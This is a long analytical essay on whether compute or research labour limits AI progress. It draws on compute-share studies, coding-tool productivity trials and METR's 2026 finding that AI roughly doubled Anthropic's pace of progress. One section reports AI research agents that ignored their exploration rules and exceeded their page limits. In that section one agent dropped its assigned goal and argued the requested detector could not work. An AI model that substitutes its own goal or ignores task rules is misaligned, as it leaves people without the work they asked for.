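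Compute matters most for the best models. The top scorer was Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period and GPT-4.5 in the last. Compute accounts for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the top models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, and they conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute.

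The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ operations, and 5,000 times that is 4 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI's upper figures for GPT-4.5, 100,000 chips for 165 days, give only about 1.4 × 10²⁷ even if every chip ran at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Overestimating its compute would make GPT-4.5 look inefficient, and the study does find it less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B is relative to Meta's. But the main result doesn't depend on the exact number. Even a 300-fold increase would have added nearly three times as much to the log-odds as shared progress did.

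Below the frontier, developers differ greatly in how much they get from each unit of compute. Microsoft gets 60.5 times as much as small developers do, while DeepSeek gets only 2.3 times as much. These figures don't rank developers by research talent, because they count a better "teacher" model as part of a developer's technique. A lab can look efficient because its small models learned from a large one that somebody else trained.

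Models from a single developer differ almost as much in compute efficiency. Even after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, and on a mathematics test the gap is 186-fold. A lab's talent doesn't change that much from one model to the next, so the gaps must come from other things, such as specialisation, fine-tuning or mistakes in the compute estimates. Comparing one model from each of two labs therefore reveals little about how good their researchers are.

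A large share for compute doesn't mean that research is compute-bound either. The study measures training compute, but a lab is compute-bound only if more compute for experiments would help it find better methods faster. Researchers also have to work out how to train a much larger model, and the study credits the resulting gain to compute. The shares also depend on how much compute varies between models. Models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. If every lab had used the same amount, compute would have explained none of the differences between their models, even if every lab had wanted more.

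The data also end five months before GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, this broke with OpenAI's practice of using about 100 times more compute for each generation. OpenAI improved its best model with a smaller training run, and that improvement would count as the result of better methods on the study's measure. But OpenAI could have used the chips it didn't need for training to run experiments, so the example doesn't show that ideas replaced compute overall.

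Some companies seem to have more chips than their own models need. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, expanded its data centres rapidly and now rents part of them to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. If a shortage of chips were the main limit on Grok, SpaceX would have good reason to keep its chips for itself. An extra chip seems to be worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX, perhaps because of Anthropic's staff or methods. However, Epoch AI attributes Anthropic's need for compute to growing user demand, so the difference may have little to do with research.

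### Growth in compute and labour since 2012

Longer-term evidence counts against one version of the compute bottleneck hypothesis. A reader of Forethought's note estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, the image classifier that began the deep-learning boom in 2012. Over the same period, the number of people working on frontier AI grew by three or four orders of magnitude. That is growth of about fourfold a year for compute and up to twofold a year for labour.

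If the two inputs are complements, the one that grows faster should make up a shrinking share of research spending. Suppose they contributed equally in 2012 and the ratio of compute to labour has since risen 10,000-fold. Compute's share should then have fallen to 2.5% if ρ = −0.4, or to 14% if ρ = −0.2. The lowest estimate for OpenAI in the table of spending is 36%. If ρ were −0.4 and the shares were equal today, compute would have accounted for 97.5% of the value of research in 2012. That is hard to believe, since AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics cards made for computer games, which cost far less than their time.

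The argument fails if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments rather than raw compute. Tom Davidson guesses that the number of these experiments has fallen slightly over the past decade. He thinks labour has grown about tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work and declining average quality. If ρ = −0.4 and the shares start equal, tenfold growth in labour with a constant number of experiments would raise compute's share to about 72%, close to Ho and Whitfill's 75%. The growth of inputs is therefore good evidence against strong complementarity between labour and raw compute, but it fits strong complementarity between labour and near-frontier experiments quite well.

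### Returns to research effort

Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They measured effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling, and compared it with existing estimates of software progress in each field. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies above the tipping point of 1, but the intervals for the other two fields extend well below it.

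A second method uses OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Each year, software efficiency improved about threefold, while OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two thirds, the average of their 59% and 75% estimates of its share of costs. With that weight, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, so *r* is about 0.96.

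These estimates don't account for fixed hardware. If σ is 1 and a lab adds no chips, only labour can grow, and labour has a weight of one third. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide *r* by three, which brings all of their central estimates below 1. The correction depends on how costs are split between labour and compute, which is uncertain. With *r* at 1.9, an explosion is possible if compute's share is below 47%, and with *r* at 1.2 only if it is below 17%. Of the four possible shares for OpenAI, only the lowest would allow an explosion, and only at the high end of the estimates for *r*.

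The correction changes the forecast from accelerating progress to slowing progress. Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three fields and leave out any compute bottleneck. They calculate that each doubling of software quality after full automation takes 76% as long as the one before, and that the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. If labour has a weight of one third, the same figures imply that each doubling takes about 46% longer than the one before.

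Ho and Whitfill consider the data weak and see errors in both directions. Language models depend on ideas from elsewhere, such as the residual connections that Transformers took from computer vision, and OpenAI draws on academic research. Neither measure of effort includes all of this work. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise *r*. Chan and colleagues, however, expect that the growth of compute over the period inflated the estimates.

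### How talent and ideas move between labs

All of these comparisons are hard to interpret because staff and compute rarely vary independently. Researchers prefer labs where they can run large experiments, and investors pay for chips at labs that employ well-known researchers. An apparent effect of compute may therefore come from the staff it attracted, and vice versa. Mertens and colleagues adjust for lasting differences between developers, but not for improvements in a lab's staff as its compute grows.

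Comparisons between labs also miss most of the value of published ideas, because a method that every lab adopts within a few months doesn't make any one lab's models better than another's. In the 809-model study, shared progress explains only 3–10% of the differences in scores, even though it cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold. The field could therefore be limited by ideas even if the differences between labs came almost entirely from compute.

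The spread of ideas also helps explain why small labs can have strong models. OpenAI spent 35 times as much on research and development compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Zhipu AI, over slightly different periods, yet the best open models trail by only months on most measures. Denain and Wu reason that labs that learn from the leaders can skip some experiments and should use a larger share of their compute for final runs. MiniMax used 22.6% of its compute for final runs, which fits this prediction, but Zhipu AI used 12.3%, which is close to OpenAI's share. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is very uncertain. Three labs are too few to show how much experimentation the followers skip.

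Ho and Whitfill recommend assigning compute budgets to researchers at random, which would separate the effect of talent from that of compute. They also suggest using existing records to check whether advances come mostly from labs with a lot of compute or repeatedly from the same people. The most informative cases would be researchers who moved to a lab with far fewer chips. If they kept finding important methods at the same rate, that would be good evidence that their ideas mattered more than the experiments they could run. Such cases are probably rare, because access to chips is one of the main things researchers look for in a lab.

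## What AI tools do for machine-learning engineering

AI coding tools may help separate the effects of labour and compute, which usually grow together in a lab. A lab can give the tools to every researcher within weeks, while its stock of chips stays about the same. If the lab is limited by ideas, much of the added labour should result in finished research. If it is limited by compute, researchers should finish their tasks sooner and then wait for experiments, and the lab's models should improve only a little faster.

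A shortage of chips is only one thing that can keep gains on individual tasks from improving a lab's results. Also, most measurements so far come from ordinary software development, where experiments take little compute.

### Gains for a task, a person, a project and a lab

Uplift is how much faster or more productive someone is with AI tools than without them, and its size depends on what is measured. For a task, it is the time saved on one piece of work, such as fixing a bug. For a person, it covers the whole working week, including the reading, planning and meetings where AI may help less. For a project, it is how much sooner a team produces something others can use, such as a released program or a paper. For a lab, the equivalent is acceleration, an increase in how fast its models improve. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of training code in Anthropic's test is a result for one task, and the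 gains for a person, project or lab are likely to be much smaller.

One reason is that people change what they work on once AI speeds up some of it. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who, without AI, spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. Her old day's work now takes six hours, an uplift of 33%. If she keeps dividing her time equally, she writes four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, so her uplift on this new work is 50%. The value of her work rises by an amount between these two figures. If value is the square root of the product of the two counts, it rises by 41%.

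The differences between the three figures grow as the tools improve. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 67% on the old work, 124% in value and 200% on the new work. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if people take it on only because AI has made it much less work. An analyst who has an agent build an elaborate dashboard may save weeks of work that she would never have done by hand.

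Estimating a lab's speed-up from its researchers' productivity gains requires an assumption about compute. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses a rule suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The rule estimates the lab's speed-up as roughly the researchers' productivity gain to the power 0.55, multiplied by the factor by which the lab's compute grows to the power 0.45. Under this rule, if researchers become twice as productive and the lab keeps the same chips, it becomes about 1.46 times as fast. To double the lab's speed, they would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. The difference between 2 and 1.46 follows from the weight the rule gives to compute, so it is not evidence of a compute limit.

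### Trials with experienced developers

The best-known experiment on single tasks found that AI made developers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Listing the tasks first kept them from making AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

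With AI allowed, tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had forecast savings of nearly 40%.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and more than half of them had never used Cursor before. Their projects were also hard for AI, with 1.1 million lines of code on average and strict standards for contributions. The trial matters today mainly because the developers' estimates of their own speedup were off by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to doubt any figure based on self-reports.

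In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, according to METR (2026). The confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

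METR considers even these figures unreliable, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. AI would probably have helped most with the missing tasks and developers, so the true speed-up is likely to be larger than the measured one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models cause "material acceleration". That may well be right, but the conclusion rests more on interviews and the likely direction of the bias than on the measured times.

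Other methods give higher estimates. METR (2026) estimated time savings for seven of its own technical staff from transcripts of their work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They finished AI-assisted tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on their real productivity gain. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. In Anthropic's survey of its own staff in March 2026, the median response was four times the output.

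The survey answers are probably too high. METR's staff, who know the 2025 trial well, reported the lowest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually enthusiastic.

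### From written code to finished software

Records of people's output don't depend on their impressions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer said engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit how much AI they used. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

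The company didn't reach its target until the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Other changes at the company may have contributed to that rise, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same month whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplies output by 1.46. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, give about 1.14 and 1.18, neither clearly different from no effect. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Because developers chose when and how heavily to use AI, the size of the effect remains uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear.

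The developers don't seem to have reached the target by artificially inflating their numbers. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure the value of the extra code.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. This fits the poor result of METR's first trial, which took place in large, mature projects. A researcher writing a short program for a new experiment may therefore gain more from AI than an engineer maintaining a lab's main training code.

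Reviewing the code became the hard part. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers also commented less and more often simply approved the changes. The share of changes that the company had to undo didn't rise, which is reassuring, but that measure misses many defects and the gradual deterioration of code that nobody fully understands.

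In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gain from lines of code to published software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a whole task alone.

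| Stage | What the count covers | Output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Program text written | 17.3 times |
| Files | Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | Saved bundles of related changes | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects | Separate projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | Versions published for users | 1.3 times |

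A 180% rise in commits therefore came with a 30% rise in releases. Some of the difference may come from how output is counted. AI may write longer code for the same function, and a release counts once even if it contains twice as many improvements as the last one. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use. But the pattern is consistent across generations of tools. Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%.

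Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of CES functions, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with new effort, such as checking and assembling the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs. If output grows without limit at one stage while the effort at the next stays constant, the next stage's output can rise by a factor of at most

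(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises for each 1% increase in what it receives. With θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. σ measures how well more code can substitute for later work on that code, which people almost always do today. It doesn't measure how well research labour can replace experiment compute, so it can't be used in models of an intelligence explosion that require that measure.

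Published software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces they checked, but that total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users need more time to discover them.

### Agents given a whole research question

Writing and releasing software is quite different from machine-learning research. RE-Bench, a benchmark that Wijk and colleagues published in 2025, tests work closer to that research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, meant to compare agents with human experts under time limits. A program scores each solution. The scores are good evidence about engineering, but not about whether an agent would have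 picked a problem worth solving, because the benchmark's designers chose the problems.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore tested agents on research questions that have no automatic score. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One is about how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other is about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables meets data unlike what it was given before. The agents received each paper's central question without its methods or results, and the paper's original authors then graded the agents' work. In this design, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, the agents cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

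Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits and full internet access. It could assign parts of the problem to copies of itself and ask several AI tools to review its drafts.

The agents did the engineering almost entirely alone. They read the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to fix only one bug, in the program that ran the agents. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

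The authors rated both papers as clear rejections, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents tested these on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up on them quickly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours and then changed its goal, arguing that no detector of the kind it had been asked for could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to this conclusion "a huge leap".

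### Whether judgement was the limit

Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. That money paid for the agents' own thinking, so they left research labour unused. According to Kirgis and colleagues, neither agent fully used its computing resources either, and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data rather than to the number of experiments. More labour of the same quality, or more GPUs, would probably have produced a longer paper with the same faults. Better choices could have produced a different paper, so the two runs were limited by ideas, but only in the sense that they needed labour of higher quality.

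This fits the distinction between implementing, generating and judging ideas. The agents implemented experiments well and produced plausible hypotheses, but they couldn't tell when a failed test was too weak to count against an idea. The AI reviewers in their own review process never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

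In a second run, Kirgis and colleagues gave the table question to GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's coding program, Codex. The agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and began to scale one up only when little was left. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this partly explains why its experiments were too small. A larger budget might have helped this agent, but planning the same budget better might have helped as much. The agent did find a real dataset for its tests, which the first agent had mostly failed to do.

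"Judgement" may also be too simple an explanation for the failures. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or got stuck on their first approach. Some failures look more like trouble keeping track of a long project. The agents exceeded the page limit, ignored rules on how long to explore, and in one run never used a paid review they had been given. Better software for managing an agent's memory might fix these problems even if its scientific judgement didn't improve. The bug in the first runs also reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, and each time the agent lost some of what it had worked out. But the agent that was reset more often didn't write a correspondingly worse paper, so the resets probably weren't the main cause.

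The study covers only two papers and one repeat run. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which could make them harsher towards a different approach. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have published the reviews and much other material so that others can check their interpretation. These biases could easily lead reviewers to reject a borderline paper, but they are less likely to explain scores this low, especially since the AI reviewers mostly rejected the papers too.

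A larger doubt is whether the result applies to leading labs. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time than the agents did, but their questions could be studied with modest hardware. The test therefore doesn't measure how much a shortage of chips slows research that needs large training runs. Labs might also make much of their progress on goals that a program can score, such as faster training, where agents already do well. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two members of the core team, agree that such work can speed up quickly but doubt, though their study doesn't test this, that it would lead to explosive progress.

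### Why output can lag behind uplift

AI tools could make a lab's researchers three times as fast and its models improve only slightly faster, even if the lab had all the chips it could use. In the software studies, a 180% rise in commits led to only a 30% rise in releases, though publishing an app doesn't require a cluster of chips for experiments. A similar gap in an AI lab therefore wouldn't by itself show that the lab had run out of compute.

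Review is one likely cause. A lab has to check code before using it in an expensive training run, and check whether an experiment measured what it was supposed to. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the reviewing, but the shadow evaluations are less encouraging for research, since the agents received sound criticism and made little use of it. Poor judgement has the same effect, because a team gains little from running badly chosen experiments quickly. Demand can also fall short. New apps brought no increase in total use, and a new training method likewise doesn't improve a lab's models until the people who train the next one adopt it.

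Kapoor and Narayanan use Amdahl's law to describe the general problem. Under this rule from computing, the parts of a job that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole job gets. If AI does half of a project a hundred times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the project finishes just under twice as fast. The speedup is the same whether people spend the slow half waiting for chips, reviewing code or working out what to try next, so an observer also has to know how they spend that time to tell what is limiting progress.

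AI labour also uses compute, which makes the comparison even less clear. At the company with the doubling target, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. If a lab runs the agents on its own chips, heavy use could leave it short of compute for experiments.

The opposite result would be easier to interpret. If a lab added research labour but kept the same chips, and its models improved nearly in proportion to the added labour, then compute could not have been limiting it much, and neither could review, judgement or demand.

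## The 2026 speed-up at Anthropic and its causes

In 2026, Anthropic's researchers began getting much more help from AI, and the company's models began to improve faster. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded in November that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI. If this happened without unusual growth in experiment compute, it would be the best evidence so far that labour can replace compute at a leading lab. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but does not rule out faster growth in experiment compute.

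### What METR measured

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and records of spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, though not about the most sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers collected data and did some of the analysis, according to extracts from the report that the blogger thezvi published.

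The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company therefore made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR's overall judgement allows for a wider range than the interval. It would not be surprised if the present pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that of March 2024 to October 2025.

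METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop further progress in the next 12 months, including shortages of data, training compute or experiment compute, and found no significant ones. It isn't confident of this, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

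### How firm the doubling is

The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. If one considers only public models, thezvi concedes, it is possible to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's own estimate was at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5, the document it published with that model, and 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Three unreleased ones finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

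The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the width of the interval. The unreleased models matter more because they make it harder to attribute the acceleration to one unusually good model. But outsiders cannot check the most recent scores, because they don't have access to those models.

A bigger uncertainty is METR's baseline. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and a return to a normal pace would then look like acceleration. The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with the leading labs. If a normal pace would have been 25% faster than Anthropic's earlier one, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.5 times. Catching up is a weaker explanation for progress in the months after Mythos Preview, when Anthropic had one of the leading models and fewer rivals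 to learn from.

Capabilities have also accelerated before without much help from AI in doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on its index began to rise nearly twice as fast in 2024, at about 15 points a year instead of 8. Coding agents were still poor at the time, so a doubling in the rate of progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. A new training method that takes little compute to scale up at first can also speed up progress for a year or two.

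AECI measures progress on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Agents may improve at these faster than at the "messy" tasks that make up much of research. Naam cites records of real work in which AI completes 80% of tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from capability scores gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Progress could still have sped up despite this gap, but Naam also finds that the length of the tasks AI can handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. If the same is true at Anthropic, the benchmark scores overstate how much faster its models are becoming useful for research.

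According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's finding of a doubling is therefore less likely to reflect its prior opinion, though METR's estimate and Anthropic's both rely on the same few models and the same index.

### What staff estimates add

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the company's models show. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Mythos 5. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

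METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in a review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse answer options and framing, and pointed out that people find it hard to judge their own gains. Technical workers in METR's own early 2026 survey reported much smaller gains than Anthropic's staff. They thought that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Anthropic's staff use stronger models than most of these workers, but that alone is unlikely to explain a figure of 12.

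Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives such claims a precise meaning. AI provides a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if a company would be equally happy keeping its AI assistance or losing all of it and having its technical employees work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing, with no loss of quality. With a twelvefold gain, a researcher with AI would get as much done in a month as the same person would in a year without it. According to the post, even a fourfold gain in this sense was very unlikely for the models of that time.

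OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update published in November 2026, reports a survey with a more useful question: what would researchers give up to keep their coding agents for three months? The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. These answers can be converted into a speed-up by assuming that a team that gave up either amount but kept its agents would work exactly as fast as the full team without agents. In a Cobb–Douglas formula, the two answers agree if compute has a weight of about 0.59 and labour 0.41, and together they imply that agents make a team about 23% faster.

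That is a rough calculation from two medians, and it concerns a different lab. Three months is also too short for a team to reorganise its work around fewer people or chips. But a twelvefold rise in labour would make the same team 2.8 times as fast, so OpenAI's researchers value their agents far less than one would expect from Anthropic's polls. If the 23% is about right for a whole lab, AI assistance alone would not double the pace of progress.

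Code output suggests a gain between these extremes. Anthropic reported in June that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI, and Kwa argued in July that this makes it plausible that its researchers are more than twice as productive. For example, if code has a weight of one third in the value of research and other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles that value, since 8^(1/3) is 2. Anthropic's system card for Mythos had put the uplift for its research and development as a whole "well short of" twofold. Kwa considered the two claims compatible because a lab's progress also depends on compute. He guessed that the overall uplift could reach twofold within the next year or so. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic may have been close to that level by October.

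### Splitting the gain between labour and compute

Anthropic's training runs kept growing, which kept raising the scores. But METR claims that training compute didn't grow faster than before, so it can't explain why the scores began to rise faster. The extra progress must have come from better methods, better data or other improvements in how Anthropic uses its training compute. For simplicity, the following calculation treats all of these as software.

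Suppose that software and training compute each contributed half of Anthropic's earlier progress. This is a reasonable guess, since Tadepalli estimates that software accounts for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon. If the total pace rises from 1 to 1.9 and training compute still contributes 0.5, software must contribute 1.4 instead of 0.5. Software progress would then be 2.8 times as fast as before, well above the headline figure of 1.9.

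The rule that Greenblatt suggested and Kwa used, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, shows what research inputs this would take. Here the rule gives the pace of software progress, and compute means experiment compute. The table gives both inputs relative to what Anthropic would have had if each had kept growing at its earlier rate. The last column uses a logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts equally.

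| Experiment compute | Research labour needed | Share of the software speed-up due to labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (earlier trend) | 6.5 times | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 times | 82% |
| 2.8 times | 2.8 times | 55% |
| 5 times | 1.7 times | 30% |

Every row gives the same 2.8-fold speed-up in software and the same 1.9-fold rise in the index. The benchmark scores therefore can't show whether Anthropic's researchers became six times as productive or less than twice. The uncertainty in the index widens the range. If experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend, the low end of METR's interval would require 3.5 times the labour and the high end 16 times.

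Experiment compute probably did grow faster. Researchers who prepare experiments more quickly need more chips to run them, so a lab that speeds up its researchers will usually want to buy more compute. Anthropic could also afford it. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Todd (2026) points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue means more money for compute. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not determine how much of it came from AI.

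If experiment compute and labour both rose 2.8-fold, METR's 80% may combine both effects. The rule would then assign 55% of that 80% to labour and 45% to compute. AI labour would explain 44% of the whole speed-up, extra experiment compute 36% and other causes 20%. AI labour would still be the largest single cause, but it would no longer account for most of the speed-up.

The difference could matter for Anthropic's safety rules. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed. Naam describes the threshold as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. If we simply split the 0.9 increase in proportion to credit, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one with 80% of the credit, or about 1.4 times with 44%. Both figures are below two, but well within the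 uncertainty of METR's estimate.

### When the 80% could still be right

METR's figure would be right if Anthropic's experiment compute had stayed close to its earlier trend. METR's unpublished evidence may support that assumption, because METR examined experiment compute closely enough to judge whether it would become a bottleneck. The acceleration would then be strong evidence against a tight compute limit, since a large increase in labour would have sped up software progress with little more compute than expected.

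AI could also be responsible for some of the growth in experiments. If agents rewrite inefficient code so that each experiment takes half as long, the same chips can run twice as many, and the increase comes from research labour. Renting a second cluster could also double the number of experiments, but that increase comes from spending on compute. Calling both "more experiment compute" would hide this difference, which matters to whether compute or ideas limit AI progress.

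Another way to defend the 80% is to ask how much slower Anthropic would be without AI. If labour and experiment compute are both 2.8 times their earlier trend, software progress is also 2.8 times its old pace. Losing only the extra labour would cut that to about 1.6 times and remove two thirds of the gain. Losing only the extra compute would cut it to about 1.8 times and remove 58% of the gain. These shares add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more useful. Most of the speed-up can therefore depend on AI while most of it also depends on compute.

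Greenblatt's rule is also uncertain because it assumes that σ is 1. If σ is lower, a given speed-up requires more labour. With compute on its earlier trend and ρ = −0.4, twelve times the labour would make software progress 2.9 times as fast and raise the total pace to 1.95 times the old one, which is almost exactly METR's estimate. Under Greenblatt's rule, the same increase in labour would raise the total pace to about 2.5 times the old one, which is also within METR's interval.

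A total of 1.9 would thus suggest that labour replaces compute rather poorly if Anthropic's staff really were 12 times as productive, but fairly well if they were about six times as productive. Determining σ from the acceleration requires reasonably accurate measurements of both the productivity gain and the growth in experiment compute, and the published evidence includes neither.

METR's finding about bottlenecks doesn't fill this gap because it is a forecast for a company that will probably keep adding chips. Such a company may never run short of experiments, even if it depends on them heavily. For the same reason, Anthropic's experience in 2026 doesn't test whether a software-only intelligence explosion is possible.

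### The redacted evidence

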